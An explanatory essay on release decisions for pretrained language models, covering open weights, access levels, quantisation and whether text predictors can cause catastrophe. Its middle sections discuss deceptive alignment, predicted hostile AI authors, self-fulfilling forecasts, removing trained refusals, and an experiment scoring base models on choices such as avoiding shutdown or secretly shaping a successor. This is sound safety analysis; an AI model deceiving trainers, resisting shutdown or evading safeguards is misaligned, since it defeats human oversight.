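# Release decisions for pretrained language models and the risks of open weights

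## What is a pretrained language model, and what does releasing one mean?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build large ones in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the program learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and academic papers. Later stages train the model to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. The developer can then keep the model private, run it as an online service, or put its files on the internet for anyone to download. Once the files are public, nobody can undo the release, which is a large part of why people argue about it. University researchers can use the files to study an advanced model, but people who want to use the model for an attack can download them too.

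### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, the developer's software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in the corpus, then adjusts the model so that this token would have got a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error, as in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), is this prediction loss:

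L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) is the probability the model assigned to that token given all the earlier ones, and the sum runs over every position in the text. The lower this probability, the more the token adds to L, and a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing.

Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", count each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model produces these invented probabilities:

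| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | dog | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The dog | chased | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The dog chased | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The dog chased the | cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to about 13.8. Multiplying the five probabilities gives one in a million, and 13.8 is the negative natural logarithm of that. If more training raises "cat" from 0.25 to 0.50, L drops by about 0.7. Pretraining consists of many such small corrections over trillions of tokens. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use as much as they can collect.

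A short program can make such a model write by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

A model must learn more than grammar to reach a low loss on a varied corpus. A model that reliably gives high probability to the next word of a chemistry textbook has learned some chemistry, even before anyone has decided what the model is for.

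### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then rambled about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, completed the same words with Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

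That further training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Lambert sorts post-training into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of requests and good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it trains on judgements about which of several answers people prefer. In the newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, and a base model generally lacks them.

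The two training stages can overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The laboratory deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of base training to prepare the models for the next stage. A recent base model may therefore be more than a predictor of ordinary web text.

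The first stage, base training, accounts for most of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days to train their model of 32 billion weights on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $2.75 million. Base training took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. These figures cover one run of a recipe the team had already worked out and exclude the research behind it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Anyone who starts from somebody else's base model avoids most of the cost. The share they avoid is changing, since the same survey found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

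### Weights, code and data

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in the network. The weights contain everything the model has learned from its corpus, and they can be stored as a file. At one byte per weight, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

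To run a model, a person needs the weights, inference code and suitable hardware. Inference code is the relatively short program that lays out the network, loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Hardware can be harder to get. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even when compressed, and about $300,000 worth of chips at its original precision. People can rent such machines instead of buying them, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. Still, Solaiman and colleagues are right to separate release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning what people can use in practice, because not everyone who may download a model can run it.

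Rebuilding a model also requires the data it was trained on and the training code, which shows how the developer cleaned and mixed the data and which training settings they used. With both, and enough computing power, an outsider can train a comparable model from scratch, change the data and train again, or look for the documents behind a particular behaviour. The weights alone are not enough for any of this, but anyone who has them can run the model, examine its internals and fine-tune it.

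### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", usually mistakenly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition of open-source AI that requires more than downloadable weights. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer need not publish data it has no right to share, but must describe them in full.

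Most downloadable models come with little information about their pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 open-source releases met 16.07. Part of this gap follows from the paper's definitions, because it classified releases partly by whether their code and data were available. Of the open-weight releases, 23 included the size of the corpus, only five included an adequate account of how the developer acquired it, and none included the training code. Disclosure is not improving either. Between successive releases in the same model family, scores fell in 11 cases and rose in six.

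A model's licence can also keep it from being open source. Meta's Llama models come with conditions on their use, so they would not qualify even if Meta published everything else. Not everyone accepts this stricter meaning. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, took "open source" to mean that a model's source code is public, and counted the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot as both open-weight and open-source.

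A few models are released in full, including Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a group of Swiss public institutions, published its weights, data, code and training recipes together. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. For the most capable downloadable models, release therefore nearly always means publishing the weights and inference code, with a partial description of the rest.

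### Levels of access

Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several intermediate arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a scale of seven steps, which reduce to five for most purposes:

- Private: only the developer's own staff can use the model. Google kept Flamingo, a model for images and text, at this level.
- Hosted chat or API: the model stays on machines that the developer or a partner controls. Outsiders send it text through a chat page, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic offers Claude this way.
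- Hosted fine-tuning: customers can also have the model trained further on their own examples, but the resulting variant stays on the host's machines. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5.
- Download of weights: anyone can copy the model and run it on their own hardware, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.
- Release of weights with data and code: anyone can also study how the developer made the model and try to make it again, as with Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

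A model at any of the first three levels is a closed model.

Models in the same family can have different levels of openness. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in a 2024 report on published weights that a company may build a closed consumer product on an open base model. Conversely, Alibaba published the post-trained weights of Qwen 3 32B but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, not the base model's weights. A claim that a company "released its model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version and components were released, and to whom.

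A model is distinct from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat page, web access and content filters. The host operates these filters and other safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home gets any refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the host's safeguards unless they add their own.

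### What a developer can and cannot take back

A company that hosts a model can update it for every user at once, tighten a filter, close an account or switch the service off at any time. CBS News described a case from 2026 in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this only because the model ran where Anthropic could see how people used it.

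A developer loses that control when it publishes the model. Anyone who has the file can make perfect copies for almost nothing and pass them on. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can delete one, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or shared. Some releases never depended on a website. For example, the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop it. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. About the most it can do is record who downloads its models so that it can send them updates, as the Apertus team does.

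*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. The statement is somewhat more credible because staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, helped write the paper with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

Developers who publish a model's weights mostly lose the ability to act on problems discovered later, while those who keep the weights retain it, but this difference is not absolute. The largest models usually run in commercial data centres, so, as NTIA observed, legal orders are somewhat more effective against open models of that size than against ones that fit on a laptop. Closed models can also be copied to some extent. Thieves may steal the weights, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*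 there was no known confirmed public case as of December 2025. Competitors can also reproduce part of a hosted model's ability without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

### Three routes to harm

The harms that matter most to a release decision are catastrophic: mass death, crippled infrastructure, or the loss of human control over AI systems. A language model could contribute to them in three ways, and the level of access to the model affects each differently.

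The model might act harmfully without anyone intending it to. This could happen at any level of release, even if the model is kept private, because developers use their own models. Tse and colleagues therefore leave loss of control out of their framework, having found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting does. They were judging how much risk publication adds, not how large the risk is overall. Their judgement may also be too quick, because if a fault of this kind came to light after release, the developer of a hosted model could repair it for every user, while old copies of a published model would keep running.

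Someone might misuse the model without modifying it, by asking it for help with an attack. They could do this through a chat page if the safeguards fail. If they download the weights instead, no company can monitor their use or cut off their access.

Someone might also train the model further to cause harm, by removing its refusals or adding skills it lacked. This requires the weights or a hosted fine-tuning service, and a host can at least inspect the examples that customers submit. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a well-meaning developer may unknowingly pass on a less guarded model.

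## Can a model that only predicts text cause a catastrophe?

A base model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and money, computers or power would not obviously help it do that. Many people conclude that such a model could contribute to a catastrophe only if someone deliberately used it to cause one, and they have a serious argument for this.

### Why a predictor would have no reason to act

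During pretraining, the model's predictions serve only to adjust its weights. The text already exists, so the predictions cannot change it, persuade anyone or make the next passage easier to predict. The weights stay fixed after training, so if an output influences a reader, nothing strengthens the part of the network that produced it.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes under the name janus, contrasts pretrained models with a hypothetical program that has the goal of predicting text correctly. Such a program would have a reason to steer people towards dull, predictable writing, to improve itself, and to resist being switched off. Researchers call these aims instrumental because they help with almost any final goal, and they are a main reason for fearing very capable goal-directed systems. Pretraining does not reward any of them, because the loss does not depend on what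 happens after a prediction. By contrast, when a program learns chess by trial and error, training reinforces a move because of what it led to.

The argument now has a mathematical version. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a training process consequence-invariant if it depends only on a fixed dataset and the starting assumptions, and never on what a prediction brought about once people used it. The condition is strict. It even forbids a developer to choose between saved versions of a model by checking which one did better after deployment. For predictors trained this way, they prove a bound that comes down to:

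P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all the possible predictors with roughly the same training loss, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If, for example, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a plan while keeping the estimates consistent with one another. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training pushes predictors towards those errors. They give arguments for both expectations but no measurements, and neither value follows from the theorem.

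The theorem applies to a kind of predictor that nobody has finished building. It would learn from data that separates "this author claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could explain why people write what they write without imitating them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't make this separation, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausibly leads models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The most careful current form of the no-incentive argument therefore does not cover the base models that developers release.

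### Prediction has no ceiling at human skill

Text can be much harder to predict than to write, so a model trained on human writing could become more capable than the humans who wrote it, although people sometimes also take comfort in thinking it cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The web probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, with lines such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model predicts text from left to right, so 8633 comes before its factors, and unless the model has memorised the line, it can give "89" a high probability only by factoring 8633. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in any useful time.

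Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. To predict the results section of a scientific paper well, a model would have to anticipate how the experiment came out. A news report describes events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. An author may have spent a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning. The commenter argued that a task's difficulty is little evidence of what a learner with limited resources will learn from it. Many people want to predict lottery numbers, for example, but that is no evidence that they can. A network also has limited capacity, and it will usually lower its loss more by improving on common text than by learning to predict rare lists of factors. The objection seems right, but it is compatible with a weaker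 claim that nothing in the training objective limits a model to human level, and that how far a given model gets has to be tested.

The phrase "only predicts text" is also less informative than it sounds. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that it confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts tokens, a human predicts sensory data, yet humans can still make plans.

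Skill does not give a model a motive. A model that could factor enormous numbers would have no more reason to break into a bank than one that could not, though it would be better at writing what a bank robber would write.

### The predictor and its characters

*Simulators* calls the network a simulator, meaning a fixed rule for continuing text, and calls the people, characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra. The essay compares the rule to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam but aren't blamed for the wrong answers. Likewise, one model can produce a patient tutor for one user and an extortionist for another, and neither character shows what goals, if any, the model itself has.

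The no-incentive argument may be entirely true of the rule, but it does not apply to the characters, whose words people read and act on. If a prompt's narrator is a smuggler with a dangerous cargo, the model writes about border crossings and bribes, because such a narrator would be thinking about them. janus generalises this into the prediction orthogonality thesis, the claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own. A better predictor does not necessarily produce cleverer characters, since it can also predict what a foolish person would write.

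The characters a language model writes are odd agents because they vanish when the scene changes. The model will also continue a story in which the villain fails through arrogance as readily as one in which the villain wins, since villains in stories often fail this way. But if a character produces a working plan, the plan still works after the character is gone.

The harm a text-predicting model could do depends mainly on whom it imitates. An accurate imitation of a decent person should be about as safe as that person, and an imitation of a criminal should be roughly as skilled as a human criminal, which is a familiar danger. This argument is weaker when someone asks the model for work that no human could have done.

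### Who would have written this?

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suppose that a powerful model only predicts text, and ask how people could use it safely. Their running example is a request for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A user might give the model the title page of a brilliant paper and let it write the rest. To continue the text well, the model has to infer what sort of author wrote it. The record of an astonishingly strong chess game would have pointed to a grandmaster in 1990 but to a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, the same shift happens for research, so a prompt that demands exceptional work is increasingly a request to predict what an AI would write.

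Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. It multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote documents of this kind, which is odds of 1 to 99. The prompt then contains something that an AI author would be 100 times as likely to produce as a human one. The odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%. Other starting points give:

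| Likelihood ratio | Probability of an AI author, from a prior of 0.1% | Probability of an AI author, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 91.0% |

If the model gives an AI author a one-in-five chance of being hostile, the 50% chance of an AI author becomes a 10% chance that the model is predicting a hostile AI. Such an AI might publish a "solution" meant to manipulate its readers, and the model's output would be its best guess at that document. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this could happen before any hostile AI exists, because the model only needs to treat one as possible. They also think the predictor need not be superhuman to be dangerous, since it would be unwise to take advice even from a human researcher who was trying their best to behave like a malign superintelligence.

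Taking more samples adds to the danger if each answer carries its own independent risk. At a 10% chance per answer, someone who asks for ten should expect one bad answer on average. But if the model assigns all its probability to one author, and only the user is unsure who that is, the answers are either all safe or all bad, so taking more samples doesn't change the chance of getting a bad one.

A prompt that claims to introduce a masterpiece gives the model little evidence that one follows, because people make such claims constantly and a model trained on the web will usually attribute them to cranks, jokes or fiction. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with a bland essay explaining that there was no single solution. A user can add evidence that the document is genuine, such as expert reviews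 or signed endorsements, but evidence that rules out cranks and jokes also raises the probability the model assigns to an AI author. The danger therefore comes mostly from determined efforts to get superhuman work out of a predictor, and much less from ordinary requests.

#### Proposed remedies

Hubinger and colleagues propose several ways to make the model predict text written by a human rather than an AI. The user could describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or could ask only about the recent past. The developer could remove AI-written text from the corpus, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. The user could also split a large problem into many small ones, each of which a human might plausibly solve in a short time. In case the model still predicts an AI author, the prompt could describe a world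 in which any AIs were built by a comparatively safe method.

Most of these measures have the same limit. A superintelligent AI, if one already existed, could fake almost any evidence that a prompt might contain. So if the model assigns a 1% probability to such an AI existing today, the AI will be the likelier explanation for any prompt describing something less than 1% likely to happen by ordinary means, however the user words it. Cleaning the corpus has another flaw, because a hostile AI could get humans to write what it wanted.

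The remaining remedy is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts could safely elicit work as advanced as a group of very capable people might produce in, say, five years under perfect conditions. They expect the method to fail beyond that level, but hope it would be enough to help make the next generation of models safe.

Their advice fits current practice badly. They want models to predict humans and consider it highly unsafe for them to predict an AI, but companies train their assistants to speak as AIs. The paper does not settle whether such an assistant is still a predictor playing one chosen character or became something else during post-training. In 2023 they could say that post-training mostly drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining, but that is less true now that so much of the progress comes from post-training.

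### Low loss does not reveal what is inside

This section has so far assumed that the model only predicts text. Training guarantees only that the model's outputs score well on the training text, and very different programs could achieve that. One would simply predict. Another would aim for accuracy over the long run and accept a bad prediction now to get easier questions later. A third would have some unrelated long-term goal, understand that it was in training, and predict well so that training would not change the goal. Researchers call this third case deceptive alignment, and on the training text it would look the same as honest prediction.

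Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think prediction is the easiest goal to instil of those they know of that might be both safe and useful, because it is simple. Any model with low loss needs a detailed picture of the world, whatever its goal. Once it has that picture, "output the most likely next token" takes very little extra to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" takes far more, because something has to specify which facts about the world count as preferences. In their account, training favours deception when the intended goal is complicated and a simple long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour. Prediction is already so simple that a long-term goal could not be much simpler.

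Two other features of pretraining make deception less likely. First, pretraining rewards a model only for its next prediction, and deception is useful only to a system with goals for the future. Second, a model can predict most text about as well without working out that it is a model in training, and it cannot deceive its trainers without knowing this.

The paper acknowledges two complications. A network needs internal machinery for long-term planning to predict people, who plan years ahead, and further training could lead the model to use that machinery for its own ends. A predictor also needs some notion of which data it is predicting. The simplest might be "whatever process is producing my inputs", which would include a simulation run by some future AI. A model that gave this possibility enough weight could start predicting whatever the simulator's operators chose to show it. Hubinger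 and colleagues doubt that prompting can fix this and would want to inspect the network's internals.

Bengio and colleagues use their bound to answer the worry about hidden goals. They argue that a harmful pattern, however it arises, would have to stay consistent across many predictions, and that such patterns are rare. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in language, which their proposed checks would miss. Both papers rely heavily on claims about what is simple or rare among possible networks, which researchers cannot yet check by looking inside a large model. The case that pretraining favours honest predictors is reasonable but much weaker than the observation that pretraining never rewards influence, which anyone can confirm by reading the training code.

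### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customers read a model's forecast of whether the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is a 95% chance of failure, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 95% of the time. If the forecast is 30%, most customers stay calm, and the bank fails 30% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average prediction loss is about 0.20 for the first and 0.61 for the second, because the first outcome is closer to certain. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this loss would choose the 95% forecast, which would usually lead to the bank's failure.

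*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the problem in general terms: a system maximising its long-run accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They also note that the problem remains even if the system cares only about its present forecast, since the bank example involves just one forecast.

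Pretraining doesn't select for or against models that choose their predictions to influence outcomes. No output during training can affect the token that follows, so a model can't improve its score through such influence. The corpus also contains no cases in which the model's forecast could have changed the outcome and the model scored better by ignoring that. How the model behaves when its forecasts can affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises beyond its training, which can't be determined from the training objective.

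The assumption that a model cannot influence the text it is trained to predict is also weaker across several generations of models than within a single training run. People publish what models write and act on it, and both the writing and its effects end up in later corpora. This alone does not reward a model for its influence. But a developer who kept whichever version had proved most accurate in public use would be selecting partly for influence, perhaps without noticing. Bengio and colleagues forbid the practice for this reason. In their design, the model predicts what would happen if a given forecast, such as 95%, were announced. Separate code then chooses which forecast to announce, even when it must choose between two self-fulfilling ones, and people can inspect how it does so.

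Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its answer. People could commit in advance to discarding the answer whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and then ask the model to assume that result. The researchers are pessimistic about this approach because other AI systems in the predicted world might still anticipate the answer and act on it. This concern seems remote for a base model used to continue stories. It would matter more for a system that issued forecasts to millions of people and whose developer judged it by the results.

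### Adding a loop and some tools

A model that only predicts text can end up acting in the world even if none of the dangers inside the model are real, because people can supply whatever it lacks. Someone can write a short program that prompts the model to list possible actions and predict the result of each, then carries out the action whose predicted result best fits a goal. The program adds the outcome to the prompt and repeats the process. If the program treats some of the model's text as commands, the system can search the web, run code or send messages. The model still only predicts text at every step, and the goal comes from the program or from the instructions its owner typed.

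A discussion under Yudkowsky's essay quotes a distinction between "static GPT", the network itself, and "dynamic GPT", the process of generating text by running the network repeatedly on its own lengthening output. A single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, but the repeated process can do far more because it can use its own text as working memory. Simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour when applied repeatedly, so completely understanding one step would not amount to understanding the whole process.

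Here the no-incentive argument can be correct about the model but not apply to the system built around it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor or agents that people build on top of one. They propose a guardrail in which the predictor estimates the harm from each action and the surrounding code blocks any action whose estimated harm exceeds a set threshold. As with any safeguard outside the model, anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose not to use it.

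By 2026, language-model agents are ordinary products. Most run on post-trained models because post-training makes a model much better at using tools. A base model with a suitable prompt can also run an agent, but less reliably.

### Evidence from base models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a base model on text about badly behaved AIs makes it predict bad behaviour from an AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary data, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

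To measure misalignment, the team used 4,174 short scenarios that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each scenario addresses the model as an AI assistant and offers two actions. In one scenario, the AI has to design its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. The misaligned action is always one that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks that action, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question.

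The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The team held out the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Base model's training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
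| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents had not covered, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not extend beyond the scenarios in the documents. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing the existing discussion, which suggests that a model needs training examples of a well-behaved AI handling a dangerous choice.

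Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, perhaps because earlier exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to suppress.

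Random guessing would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% from a small model may reflect confusion as much as any leaning. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by confusion. The post-training used as a comparison for the synthetic documents was also fairly weak, since its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse and not with AIs that seek power or deceive. It included none of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The team trained each model only once, and none was capable enough to test on long tasks with tools. The results therefore show which of two written options small models select, but not what a large model would do with a computer.

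Within those limits, the experiment supports the account in *Simulators*. The models had no incentive to seek power, yet they assigned power-seeking choices to an AI character, and how often they did so depended on the text about AIs in their training data. The results can be explained without assuming that the predictor has a goal. Publishing a base model's weights also releases its learned expectations about how AIs behave, and part of their effect can survive post-training by someone else.

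Other evidence is weaker. The closest thing to an observed case of the AI author comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who had a GPT-3.5 model write an essay on the future of AI. The model ended by crediting the essay to "an AI writer". OpenAI had already fine-tuned that model to follow instructions, which may explain the answer. When the researchers tried similar prompts on the base version, they got a lot of repetition and memorised text. The same paper describes deceptive predictors and deliberately self-fulfilling forecasts as possible results of training, but reports no example of either.

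The lack of examples is mildly reassuring. EleutherAI, a research group that published some of the early open models, was similarly reassured that models of GPT-3's size had not ended the world. But most of these mechanisms require a model that can reason well about AI systems, its own situation or its effect on readers, so weak models would not show them even if the arguments are right. The exception is the loop with tools, since people already build agents out of language models every day, and publishing the weights lets anyone do so without asking the developer.

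## What can others do with published weights or training code?

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model privately, train it further, use it to train another model, or merge it with other models, all without telling the developer. In practice, their options depend mostly on their hardware and skill. Training code is less useful to most people because it helps only those who can afford to train their own model.

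### Fitting a model into memory

A computer uses a model's weights again for every token it produces, so it works fastest when all of them sit in the memory of its AI chips. The space they need is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026), a page of teaching material from Harvard University, applies this to a Meta model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 GB, so the model needs at least two. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 35 GB and fits on one chip.

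Storing the weights less precisely in this way is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Suppose the weights in one small block of the network lie between −0.8 and 0.7. The software can store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, and store a single scale factor of 0.1 for the whole block. A weight of 0.237 becomes 2, which the computer reads back as 0.2. This rounding makes the weights slightly wrong, but the errors partly cancel out when the network adds up thousands of products.

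Harvard Edge estimates that 4-bit weights reduce the model's accuracy by roughly 2–5%. A smaller reduction in precision can even make a model better for the user. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, an 8-bit copy of a similar model, needs about half the memory of the 16-bit original and runs 1.5 times as fast on an H100.

Quantisation needs no new data, as NTIA pointed out, and most users don't have to do it themselves because they can download quantised copies. Hugging Face's download page for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, lists 37 quantised copies and three fine-tuned ones.

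The chips need some memory beyond the weights. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20% as a rule of thumb, which brings the 16-bit model to 168 GB. Much of the extra memory stores intermediate results for the tokens already read, so the network doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Harvard Edge gives a figure of 160 megabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, but this seems to be a mistake, because the model dimensions on the same page imply about 1.3 GB. At 1.3 GB per conversation, an 80 GB chip that holds the 4-bit model has room for about 33 conversations at once. A company with thousands of customers therefore needs many chips, while someone working alone needs little more memory than the weights take up.

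### Why the largest models still need a server

The most capable open-weight models are much bigger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion. The same formula gives:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | H100 chips needed to hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | 5 |
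| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, so only 104 billion of its weights, less than 4%, help produce any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts. Users can keep the idle experts in ordinary memory or on a disk, but the model then runs much more slowly because the computer has to fetch them.

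Quantisation can't shrink Kimi K3 much further, because Moonshot already trained it to work with 4-bit weights. Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. This is somewhat larger than the table suggests, probably because the file also contains scale factors and some weights at higher precision. Loading the model would take 20 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process prompts. The only Dell machine that Moonshot's page lists as compatible is a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

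Few individuals own such a machine, but many could afford to rent one. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, twenty H100s cost $40 an hour. A server with eight, enough for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, costs $16 an hour. People can also pay by the token. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most of them charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, the same as Moonshot.

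Many people will therefore use the largest open-weight models on somebody else's computers, much as they use closed ones. The host can see their requests and refuse them. But users can choose among several hosts, none of which the developer controls, and anyone who rents servers directly can run the model without a host's filters.

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on an independent index of AI capabilities. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many weights and came only a few weeks later. Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. The best open-weight models still require a server, but that is a poor reason to expect their capabilities to stay out of most people's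 reach.

### Adapting a model

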